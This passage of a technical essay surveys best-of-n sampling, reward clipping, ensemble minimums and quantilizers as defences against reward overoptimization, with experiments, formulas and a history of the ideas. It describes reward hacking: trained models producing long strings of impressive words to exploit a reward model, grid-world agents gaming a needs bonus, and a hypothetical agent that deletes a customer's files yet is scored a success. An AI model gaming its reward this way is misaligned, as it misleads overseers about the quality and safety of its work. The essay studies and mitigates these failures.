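Stopping at the first response that reaches the cap is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. But satisficing alone does not limit harm, because it allows any acceptable option to be chosen. The quantilizer bound comes from drawing the acceptable option at random from the base distribution.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes SITAlign, which maximizes a primary quality such as helpfulness while requiring secondary ones such as harmlessness to meet thresholds. To motivate this, the paper scored responses from a small language model with a harmlessness reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. Nearly 10% could therefore be harmful, and these may well score higher for helpfulness if the user asked for something dangerous.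 If 10% of the responses that met the threshold were harmful and also scored highest for helpfulness, best-of-64 among responses that met the threshold would return a harmful one 99.9% of the time, compared with 10% for choosing one at random.

SITAlign adjusts the probability of each token instead of choosing among complete responses, so this calculation does not apply to it directly. Its thresholds apply to expected scores, so individual responses can still fall below them.

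Constrained PPO, a training method that Dai and colleagues describe, uses satisficing for the average reward. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers first train models without a KL penalty and note the proxy reward at which a gold reward model's score starts to fall. They repeat this several times, take the most cautious value, and train the final model to reach that reward without exceeding it. The target therefore depends on the gold reward model being a good substitute for the true reward.

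### A cap as pessimism

Capping lowers every score r above the cap t by r − t. We can treat this reduction as a penalty for uncertainty, but its size depends only on the score. Two responses that both score 2.1 get the same reduction, even if the reward model was trained on thousands of examples like one and none like the other. An overrated response that scores just below the cap gets no reduction.

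In the earlier hospital example, the hospital almost never picks the one good treatment among 21 if it chooses the highest estimate, but it picks that treatment over 99% of the time if it first subtracts three standard errors from each estimate. If it instead caps the estimates at 0.4 and breaks ties at random, the good treatment usually ties with about seven useless ones, and the hospital picks it about 14% of the time.

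### A cap against heavy-tailed errors

Capping removes the extremely high proxy scores that make heavy-tailed errors dangerous. If the capped proxy and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so it is light-tailed and the KL argument applies. For best-of-64, however, the resulting bound on the rise in average error is 2.52, which is uninformative because an error in this range can rise by at most 2. If the true reward has no lower limit, the error can still have a heavy tail, because a cap on the proxy does not limit how bad an output can be.

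In the long run, the cap stops quality from declining further as n grows. When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, ordinary best-of-n can fall back to the base model's average quality. With a cap set for each prompt, quality instead approaches the average of the top fraction q.

That average may be poor, because clipping leaves bad outputs tied with good ones. In the earlier example, 5% of base responses are wrong but outscore everything else. Capping rewards at the threshold for the top tenth of responses lowers the chance that best-of-64 returns a wrong one from 96% to 50%, which is still ten times the chance for a single draw.

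The cap also discards any real information in the ranking of responses above it. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how errors in different parts of the ranking affect training with a KL penalty. If a reward model reverses the order of the best responses, the win rate eventually collapses as KL divergence grows. If the model ranks the top 10% correctly, the win rate is nearly optimal at moderate KL divergence, even if the model misjudges the rest.

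With best-of-64, the cap lowers the mean true quantile from 0.985 to 0.950 if the ranking within the top tenth is correct, and raises it from 0.915 to 0.950 if that ranking is reversed.

Zhang and colleagues try instead to rank the best responses more accurately. They asked GPT-4.1 to compare pairs of very good responses and write new checklist criteria that distinguish them. Training Qwen3-8B-Base with the refined checklists raised its win rate against a stronger version of the model from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts, and from 21.7% to 34.4% on medical ones. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the gains show better agreement with its preferences.

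### The ideal solution to training with a capped reward

Per-prompt caps can also give a density-ratio guarantee in reinforcement learning, at least in theory. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal solution gives each response a density ratio of

$$w(y)=\frac{e^{\min(r(y),t)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\min(r,t)/\beta}\right]}.$$

When reward is clipped at t and the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each response's base probability by e^(clipped reward/β) divided by the average of that quantity over base responses. The numerator is at most e^(t/β). If a fraction q of base responses reach the cap, the denominator is at least q·e^(t/β). The density ratio is therefore at most 1/q for any positive β, and as β approaches zero, the policy approaches the q-quantilizer. With no KL penalty, every policy that always reaches the cap is optimal, including one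 that always returns the same harmful output.

A saturating curve gives a weaker guarantee because it never becomes flat. With Wang and colleagues' transformation, the top 15% of base responses have a sigmoid of at least 1/2. By the same argument, the density ratio is at most 2^(1/β)/0.15. This bound is about 13 for β = 1 and about 6,800 for β = 0.1.

Benjamin Kolb's research proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* suggests using the log-sigmoid of (r − t)/α and gradually reducing α during training. This makes the curve steeper, and the ideal solution approaches a quantilizer. The proposal describes sampling above a score threshold as a slightly restricted form of quantilization. It outlines experiments but reports no results.

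Another option is to replace each score with its quantile among the base model's responses to the same prompt. For small β, the ideal density ratio is then at most about 1/β. *Apertus* (2025) trained open language models with a method based on such quantile rewards. The method did about as well as DPO for the 8-billion-parameter model and better for the 70-billion-parameter one.

These limits apply to ideal solutions, which a trained model only approximates. Bounding the reward alone gives a much weaker guarantee. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and β is 0.005, the general limit on the density ratio is e²⁰⁰.

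### Experiments with capped and transformed rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
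|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred at the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score from five reward models with averaged parameters | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference score | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model's average response length was 899. Training on the original score produced strings of impressive technical words and long answers that missed the question. Clipping around the running mean did no better, probably because the cap rose with the scores as the model learned to exploit the reward model. Fu and colleagues call the sigmoid method PAR. It compares each response with up to ten reference responses to the same prompt, and one reference worked about as well as ten. PAR also beat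 the averaged reward models, although this experiment did not include an ensemble minimum.

Fu and colleagues also tested fixed ceilings, such as replacing r with min(r, 5). Lowering the ceiling and strengthening the KL penalty both reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate. The main comparison used a single KL coefficient of 0.005, which makes the effects of clipping and the penalty hard to separate. Dividing all scores by ten has the same effect on the objective as making the KL penalty ten times stronger, so rescaling by the minimum and maximum may have worked because it strengthened the penalty relative to the reward.

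Wang and colleagues trained models with many penalty strengths, so their experiments are better evidence that the shape of the curve matters. Their transformed reward gave higher win rates than the original at every level of KL divergence. It also reduced unnecessary lists and routine advice to consult a professional. When Fu and colleagues tested the same transformation, it did much better than the original score, but the win rate still fell during training.

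When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass through the data, win rates fell for the rescaled reward and the averaged reward models but stayed high for PAR. The sigmoid tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8 and was less reliable above that. PAR still rewards increases from 0.8 to 1, so it reduces the incentive to exploit the less reliable scores but doesn't remove it.

Part of PAR's benefit comes from numerical stability. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. With Gemma2-9B, the win rate fell to zero under the original score, while PAR remained stable. The difference was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic and divides scores by their spread within each group of responses. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the original score and ended near 62% under PAR. With Qwen3-4B-Base,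 the original score did slightly better, 84% to 81%. Fu and colleagues say that PAR has little effect on the best win rate reached during training. It mainly gives developers more time to stop training before quality falls.

Capping overestimated rewards may not be enough to prevent failure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a bad output even when its proxy reward is only mediocre.

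Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found a more extreme failure with small agents in a simulated grid world. The agents earned a reward for reaching a goal behind a locked door, plus a bonus totalling at most 0.75 per episode for satisfying artificial needs. When an extra action let agents reset their needs directly, only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. On all 200 layouts checked, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75, so ignoring the task was never the best policy, but the learning algorithm failed to find the better one. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each use of the reset action restored success in every run.

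## Choosing n from measured outcomes

The bounds on average quality depend on quantities that are hard or impossible to measure, such as coverage and the size of rare errors. A developer can instead label answers to a sample of prompts and choose n from the results. Suppose best-of-64 answers 4 percentage points more of 500 test prompts correctly than a single draw does, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The average gain on similar prompts is then above about 1.5 points with 95% confidence, whatever errors the reward model makes. But harmful outputs could become 64 times as common without changing the measured gain.

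### A test on 500 prompts

To run this test, the developer picks 500 prompts at random from real traffic, gets one ordinary answer and one best-of-64 answer to each, and has someone mark all 1,000 answers right or wrong. Suppose the best-of-64 answer is right and the ordinary answer wrong on 38 prompts, and the reverse happens on 18. The gain is 20/500, or 4 percentage points. The difference on each prompt is 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of 56/500 − 0.04² = 0.110, so the standard error is √(0.110/500), or 1.5 points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 4 − 1.645 × 1.5 ≈ 1.5 points.

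This calculation assumes that the developer chose n = 64 before seeing the labels. If the developer tests eight values of n, none of which makes a difference, and the estimates are independent, at least one lower bound will be positive 34% of the time, which is the same problem the hospital had with its 21 treatments. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the eight tests corrects for this, and the lower bound falls to about 0.25 points.

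Small gains take many more labels to detect. With the same variance, a measured gain of 1 point needs about 3,000 prompts before even the uncorrected lower bound is positive.

### Estimating best-of-n from old labels

Sometimes a developer has only past records, each with a prompt, one answer from the base model and a user's feedback on it. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate the true reward of best-of-n from such records. Their method also needs a predictor of true reward, fitted on other data, and a pool of extra unlabelled responses to each prompt. It doesn't need the model's weights or response probabilities.

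It works because the density ratio of best-of-n depends only on how a response ranks. By sampling more responses to the same prompt and counting how many the recorded one beats, the developer can estimate its density ratio ŵ. For each prompt, the method computes

$$\hat v + \hat w\,(y-\hat\mu).$$

Here v̂ is the winner's predicted reward averaged over all groups of n responses from the pool, y is the label on the recorded response, and μ̂ is that response's predicted reward. The average over prompts estimates the true reward of best-of-n, and the same pool can be used for every n.

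The second term corrects for the predictor's errors. Weighting base responses by their density ratios gives the same average as sampling from best-of-n, so this term equals, on average, the amount by which the predictor underestimates the outcomes of selected responses. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the predictor is bad, and a good predictor makes it less noisy.

At large n, the result depends mostly on a few labels. With n = 64, a recorded response at the 99th percentile has a weight of 34. If its predicted reward was 0.8 and it was labeled wrong, that prompt alone contributes a correction of −27. A response at the median has almost no weight. In the experiments, 3,973 labels were equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted ones at n = 256.

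For n = 64, matching 500 direct labels takes about 16,000 recorded ones, ignoring any help from the predictor. A developer who can still collect labels should therefore label the selected answers directly.

### Two rules for choosing n

The first rule, value maximization, selects the n with the highest estimated true reward. The second, safe improvement, estimates the gain over a single draw for each n and subtracts a multiple of its standard error to get a lower bound. It selects the n with the largest lower bound, or n = 1 if none is positive. The multiple comes from simulating how far off all the estimates could be at once, so the bounds hold simultaneously for every n on the list.

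Safe improvement applies pessimism to a short list of values of n instead of to every possible response. The premise of the pessimism theorem is then much easier to meet, because the errors are sampling errors in averages, which can be measured from the data. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the chosen n is at least as good as a single draw with a probability that approaches 95% or more as the number of labelled prompts grows, but their theorem doesn't say how many prompts are enough.

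Both rules were tested on GSM8K, with 512 stored responses per question and nine values of n from 1 to 256. Each of 100 runs revealed one label for each of 3,973 questions, and the results were measured on a separate set of 1,319 questions. The table gives the average gain over a single draw in percentage points, with the share of runs that chose a harmful n in brackets.

| Reward model | Base model | Always best-of-256 | Value maximization | Safe improvement |
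|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | 4.23 | 4.51 (0%) | 3.98 (0%) |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | 23.71 | 22.91 (0%) | 20.57 (0%) |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.92 | 15.07 (0%) | 14.12 (0%) |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | 3.11 | 2.91 (0%) | 2.23 (0%) |

A harmful n here means one that lowers average accuracy. Safe improvement made such choices much rarer, but it also reduced the gain when the reward model was good. Its harm rates of 12% and 14% were still well above the 5% that the theorem guarantees in the limit. At n = 256, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, because so few labels had any weight. Adding n = 512 to the list raised the two harm rates to 24% and 33%. A developer should leave out values of n for which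 the records contain little information.

A cruder method skips the correction and chooses the n with the highest predicted reward. The predictor's estimates at n = 256 were off by 1.3 to 9.7 points, but the method still gained more on average than value maximization in all six cases. It did well because the predictor's errors were similar across values of n and its estimates had little noise. In a simulation where the predictor strongly overrated the same bad responses as the reward model, the method lost 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while both corrected rules gained about 0.07. The correction adds noise, but it is worth using when the predictor may share the reward model's mistakes.

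### Finding the peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look directly for the n at which true reward peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs both the proxy reward and the true reward of every response in a calibration sample. It converts proxy rewards to quantiles u and uses the true reward r(u) at each quantile. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the average of r(u) with weights nuⁿ⁻¹, and it stops changing where

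$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du=0.$$

HedgeTune solves this equation for n. In one of the paper's examples, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the true reward peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the 100th. With the peak scaled to 1, the average true reward rises from 0.19 for a single draw to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, then falls to 0.27 at n = 100.

The method relies on an overly general theorem that the true reward of best-of-n has at most one peak or trough for any bounded r(u). Suppose responses are correct between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and wrong everywhere else. Accuracy is then 40% for one draw, 61% for n = 3, 5% for n = 45 and 63% for n = 1,000. The equation has two solutions, and one of them is the worst n in that range. *Whether or Where?* proves the correct version, that the curve for best-of-n has no more turns than r(u). A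 developer with HedgeTune's data can avoid the problem by computing the average true reward for every n and choosing the n with the highest.

In their most realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. That requires about ten million true rewards, which was feasible only because they used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n increased, and this pattern was more marked when the proxy's training labels were noisy or few. In others, it fell from the start, so n = 1 was best. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that HedgeTune also gives no margin of error.

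*Whether or Where?* chooses a limit on n using half of the labelled data and checks it on the other half to guard against chance. Among 65 combinations of task and reward model, declines at large n were rare and occurred only in code generation.

Extrapolating a rising accuracy curve to larger n is unsafe, because rare reward model errors can matter more as n grows. If a reward model fails only on the 0.01% of responses it scores highest, the failure can lower accuracy by at most 0.64 points at n = 64, but by as much as 63 points at n = 10,000.

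Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, try to do without labels. They fit two normal distributions to the reward scores and assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. If the wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, their highest score eventually overtakes that of the correct ones, at roughly

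$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n\* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, it is about 260, so a small error in the fit changes the answer tenfold. And if the reward model prefers wrong answers on average, the method mistakes them for the correct ones.

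### Finer control than whole values of n

Going from one candidate to two raises the win rate from 50% to 67%, with nothing in between. Soft best-of-n, with its random choice weighted by e^{βr}, can reach the values in between. A β of zero ignores the scores and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-n. (Some papers use the temperature, 1/β, instead.)

For the four answers to the pen-price question, ordinary best-of-4 always returns the wrong answer D. Soft selection returns a correct answer 8% of the time with β = 5, 46% with β = 1 and 52% with β = 0.3. Ignoring the scores gives 50%, so the best setting uses this reward model only slightly.

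*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the ideal KL-constrained solution to soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. For n = 64, this bound is 0.02 nats with β = 2 but 86 nats with β = 10, which is too loose to be informative. The KL-constrained solution is optimal only for the proxy reward, so choosing β still requires measuring true rewards.

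Khalaf and colleagues tuned β in this way. When they reversed the ranking of the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n at the same n, from about 50 candidates onwards. In their experiments with trained reward models, soft best-of-n matched ordinary best-of-n at its best n and stayed near that level as n grew. Tuning β is also harder than tuning n, because true reward can have several peaks as β changes and the estimates are numerically unstable.

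They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each prompt, averaging 1 + μ. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy quantile. Its density ratio at the top of the ranking is 1 + μ, the same cap as best-of-n with n = 1 + μ. However, its true reward is an average of the true rewards at different values of n, so it can't exceed that of the best single n. For a developer who cares about average true reward, finding a good whole number n matters more than being able to adjust the average number of draws continuously.

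### Setting a density-ratio cap from measured losses

The same approach can control losses instead of maximizing reward. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a more capable but untested one. It limits the density ratio between the two and uses rejection sampling to draw from the resulting policy. To set the limit, it reweights losses measured under the safe policy, then loosens the limit from its strictest value as long as the estimated loss, plus an allowance for error, stays within the user's tolerance.

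Unlike the guarantee for safe improvement, theirs holds for finite data. It assumes that losses are bounded and that changing one observation rarely changes the chosen limit much. The method also needs the probability of each response under both policies. An API may not provide these probabilities, although for best-of-n their ratio could be obtained from ranks.

Prinster and colleagues tested the policy limit on active learning and the design of biological molecules, where moderate limits sometimes improved results by avoiding wasted trials. Their language-model experiment used medical questions to test a related method for controlling the rate of false claims. The guarantee applies to average loss. Certifying a rate of one in a million would still require at least about a million observations.

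### What a measured gain covers

The lower bound of 1.5 points in the first example applies to average accuracy on prompts like the 500 in the test. It doesn't guarantee an improvement on each prompt, since best-of-64 did worse than the single draw on 18 of them.

The measured average also applies only to the mix of prompts tested. Suppose best-of-64 gains 5 points on the 90% of prompts that are routine and loses 5 points on the 10% that are difficult, which gives the measured average of 4. If difficult prompts grow to 60% of traffic, the average becomes a loss of 1 point. The best n can also differ between kinds of prompt. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) measured best-of-n for image generation, and accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at n = 32. On prompts that asked for new objects, accuracy peaked at n = 20 and was 0.6 points lower by n = 32.

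Rare harm is very unlikely to appear in the test. Even if best-of-64 raised the harm rate in the running example to its limit of 64 in a million, a test of 500 answers would have only about a 3% chance of including a harmful one. With a correct answer worth 1 and a harmful one worth −10,000, as before, the expected loss from the extra harm would be about 16 times the measured gain.

More prompts would not help with harms that the labels miss. If the person marking the answers checks only the final number, an agent that gets it right but deletes a customer's files along the way counts as a success. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model or a larger reward model to supply the true rewards, which makes large samples practical. But if that judge also overrates long or well-formatted answers, the measured gain will include the error that the test was meant to detect.

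## Whether the theory preceded the practice

Jessica Taylor described quantilizers in 2015, about five years before OpenAI researchers published results from choosing a language model's outputs with a learned reward model. The theory came first, but those researchers gave practical reasons for using best-of-n, mainly that it needs no training. Theory had more influence on ensemble minimums, because they came from fields that already had arguments for caution. Reward clipping began as a way of training one algorithm on many video games. Theorists have since designed new selection methods, and the clearest cases of adoption are methods that reduce the computation best-of-n needs or simplify training, rather than methods that limit rare harm.

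### Sample-and-rank in chatbots

A form of best-of-n without a reward model appeared in January 2020 in Meena, a Google chatbot. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana et al., 2020) calls it sample-and-rank. Meena sampled 20 replies and returned the one to which it gave the highest probability.

Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to avoid bland replies. Beam search, a common alternative, builds replies token by token and keeps only a fixed number of the most probable beginnings. When asked why it liked the ocean, the model with beam search gave ten replies. Seven were variants of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." and the other three were variants of "Why don't you like the ocean?" Random sampling gave varied replies, and ranking picked a probable one among them. Adiwardana and colleagues cite chatbots from 2016 and 2017 that had already reranked candidate replies.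 By April 2020, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) counted sample-and-rank among the well-known ways to generate a reply.

The cap on density ratios holds for any selection rule, so here too no reply becomes more than 20 times as likely as in a single draw. But Taylor was worried about a score that gives high values to strange actions, while Meena's score was highest for the replies to which the model assigned the highest probability.

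### Selection with a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They also tried sampling N summaries, scoring them with the reward model and keeping the highest-scoring one, which they call a simple alternative.

Summaries selected by best-of-n helped to train later reward models, appearing in about 12,000 of the roughly 65,000 human comparisons behind the final ones. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to test scoring methods, with up to 2,048 candidates. When they selected by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by a reward model. They considered best-of-n inefficient but liked it for this test because it is simple and depends only on how the candidates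 are ranked.

In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They aimed to improve on ordinary fine-tuning. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them right or wrong, and trained a verifier to predict the labels. On test problems, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest.

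Two months later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) used best-of-n with a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues suggest that extra attempts may help by using more computation. Selection also lets the model visit many more websites and judge what it found in hindsight. To use computation efficiently, they set n to 4 for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

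Both OpenAI teams knew that a model could exploit the reward model, and both added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning partly for that reason. Nakano and colleagues present best-of-n as another way to optimize the reward, and justify it on the grounds that it requires no training. Stiennon and colleagues come closer to the later safety reading when they call the result of best-of-n a "mildly optimized policy". By their formula, best-of-512 had a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from the starting model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for their two final reinforcement learning models. Best-of-n would need about three million candidates to reach 14 nats.

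### Formulas that came with the practice

Stiennon and colleagues gave the KL formula for best-of-n without a proof, in a footnote to an appendix. They used it to show that reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model than best-of-n did at the same average reward, although people judged the two about equally good. Gao and colleagues credit that appendix for the formula. Theorists proved only later that the formula is an upper bound and can be far too high when responses repeat.

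Another formula from the same period contains the density ratio itself. To estimate how best-of-n performs at many values of n, a researcher can draw N answers once, sort them by proxy reward and reuse them. The answer in position i, counting from the lowest score, is the best of a random group of n with probability

$$\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Averaging the true rewards with these weights gives an unbiased estimate for any n up to N. In the pen-price example, the answers from lowest to highest score are C (wrong), A (right), B (right) and D (wrong). The estimated accuracy is 50% for one draw, 50% for best-of-2, 25% for best-of-3 and zero for best-of-4.

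The top answer has a weight of exactly n/N, n times its weight in a plain average. For large N, the other weights approach nFⁿ⁻¹/N, where F is the proxy quantile. Gao et al. and Coste et al. both credit this estimator to the WebGPT paper. The factor of n was therefore routine in best-of-n calculations by 2021, and it came from counting groups of answers rather than from quantilizer theory.

### The minimum of several estimates

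Taking a minimum has a longer history in reinforcement learning. In 2018, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced TD3, an algorithm that learns two estimates of an action's future reward and trains on the lower one. They were correcting a known bias. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest noisy estimate tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated. The lower of the two estimates can still exceed the true value. If their errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, both estimates are too high a quarter of the time.

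Jin and colleagues published their pessimism theorem in 2020, and Coste and colleagues applied ensembles to language-model rewards in 2023. Coste and colleagues say they were inspired by the broader finding in machine learning that combining several estimators makes predictions more robust. For the minimum, they cite two textbooks on optimization, where preparing for the worst case is a standard technique. For the variance penalty, they cite work on offline reinforcement learning and imitation. They don't cite TD3, Jin and colleagues, or Taylor.

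The variance penalty still has theory behind it. They cite MOPO, a 2020 algorithm for offline reinforcement learning from which the penalty descends. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, and its designers proved that the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return if the penalty is large enough. The pessimism theorem needs the same kind of premise, but nobody has shown that MOPO's premise holds for reward models.

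### Clipping in Atari games

The best-known early use of reward clipping was meant to handle the enormous differences in scores between games, not to guard against mistaken rewards. In 2013, DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games, counting every gain in points as 1 and every loss as −1 so that the same learning rate would work for every game. The designers accepted that the agent could no longer tell a large gain from a small one.

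The game score was the true objective in that work, so there was no proxy to distrust. Wang and colleagues (2024) and Fu and colleagues (2025) did reshape rewards to reduce overoptimization, but in reinforcement learning, part of the benefit still came from more stable training.

| Practice | Early example | Reason given | Formal reading | Date of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a reward model | 2020 | No training needed | Quantilization | 2015 |
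| KL formula for best-of-n | 2020 | Comparison with reinforcement learning | Proven upper bound | 2024 |
| Minimum over reward models | 2023 | One member may avoid the error | Pessimism | 2020 |
| Reward clipping | 2013 | One learning rate for many games | Quantilization, with random tie-breaking | 2015 |

### A rediscovery in robot planning

Carey reports that researchers in model-based planning independently rediscovered quantilization, citing *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017). Mishra and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a simulated robot arm would move, then searched for actions that the network predicted would succeed. The search exploited the network's errors. With simpler prediction models, it found plans in which an object moved without being touched, or the arm passed through it.

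To fix this, they trained a second network on short sequences of actions from the training data. Each sequence corresponds to a code of eight numbers, and the planner searches over codes instead of actions, so it considers only movements like those in the data. With this restriction, the arm's real performance closely matched the prediction.

This is the problem Taylor had in mind, with the network's prediction as the proxy reward and the training data as the base distribution. Mishra and colleagues do not cite Taylor, which supports Carey's word "independently", but "rediscovered" seems too strong. They independently found the value of staying close to familiar actions, but their planner is not a quantilizer. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction of the base distribution, while this planner looks for the single best code. Its objective allows it to choose a code that random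 sampling would almost never produce, so the density ratio has no cap and the bound on expected cost does not apply.

### What the citations can show

Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's paper in a list of approaches to reducing overoptimization in general, so they evidently knew of quantilizers. Their analysis of best-of-n, however, uses KL divergence and a curve fitted to experimental data.

A missing citation is weaker evidence, since researchers also pick up ideas in conversation and from forums. Stiennon and colleagues' phrase "mildly optimized", for example, may echo "mild optimization", which Taylor and other MIRI researchers had used in 2016 as the name of a research problem, with quantilizers as one approach to it. Stiennon and colleagues also say that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated their work, so some of them may well have known the idea. But the phrase is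 also an ordinary description of what best-of-n does.

Better evidence is that people easily reached the method by other routes. Meena's designers arrived at nearly the same procedure while trying to make a chatbot less dull. Anyone with a model that gives varied outputs and a way of scoring them is likely to think of keeping the best, so best-of-n would almost certainly exist even if nobody had written about quantilizers.

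Taylor's purpose was also very different from summarizing Reddit posts, since MIRI presented the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing for very capable agents. One worry was that an agent told only to do well enough might build a second agent that maximizes, because that would be an effective way to meet its goal. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if such an action were rare under the base distribution. Developers could apply best-of-n to a chatbot's replies in 2020 without relying on that argument.

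### Methods derived from the theory

Later work on quantilizers mostly extended the theory. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post, addresses sequences of decisions, where MIRI had acknowledged a weakness. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a set of states in which each action leads, possibly by chance, to a next state. The post shows that the generalized quantilizer can choose using only the current state, and does not need to know the time if it discounts the future at a constant rate. It also gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. These results are of little direct help with language models, because every possible text is a separate state, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion two-token texts.

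Pessimism led to more practical designs, including InferenceTimePessimism for choosing among samples and PEPO for training on comparisons. Both have been tested in experiments, but there is little public sign that companies use either in products. Companies rarely publish their selection rules in detail, so the lack of public evidence proves little. The method Anthropic described for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ordinary best-of-n with a filter.

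The theory that developers have most clearly adopted concerns compute and training. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 1.1 with Sessa and colleagues' method of imitating best-of-n, and the developers of Apertus used quantile rewards. Neither choice depended on a bound on rare harm.

The difficulty of implementing quantilizers is at most part of the reason they have not spread. Choosing at random among the six highest-scoring of 64 candidates would take about a line of code and cut the largest density ratio to a sixth, though it would lower average quality somewhat. A benchmark could detect that drop if the reward model is good, but it would almost never contain the one-in-a-million output that the change protects against. Developers who judge methods by average scores will therefore keep choosing the top answer. InferenceTimePessimism faces a similar obstacle, since best-of-n with a well-chosen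 n gave about the same accuracy with one less setting to explain.

### The argument over post hoc explanation

A sceptic can say that the formal readings only give new names to old habits. WebGPT chose n according to how much computation it required, and the Atari agent's designers clipped rewards to simplify training. The cap of n on the density ratio follows from counting draws. The number of theories that fit the same practice is also suspicious, because they recommend different methods. Best-of-n is close to optimal for limiting KL divergence, but about twice as risky as necessary for limiting the largest density ratio. Someone who picks the standard after seeing the method can make the method look well designed.

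The reply is that the date of a proof has no bearing on whether it is true or useful. Taylor's bound is also hard to dismiss as a rationalization of best-of-n, since Taylor published it before anyone was selecting language-model outputs with a reward model. Only its application to best-of-n came later. The later theory also gave practitioners new reasons to change what they were doing, so it is more than a name for existing practice. It corrected the KL formula for short answers. It also explains why choosing at every step of a long task can multiply the risk far more than choosing once at the end, and why a cap on rewards protects against harm only with random tie-breaking.

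Historically, then, it is fair to call the theory a post hoc explanation of best-of-n and clipping, but only partly fair for ensembles. This does not refute any of the bounds, but it does mean that the methods' popularity is no evidence that they meet the bounds' premises, because their designers had no reason to check those premises. Unlike WebGPT's designers, someone who started from the quantilizer bound would choose n by measuring how often the base model causes harm, deciding what rate of harm is tolerable, and dividing the tolerable rate by the base rate. If the base rate is one in a million and the tolerable rate is ten in a million, n can be at most 10, however much computation is available.
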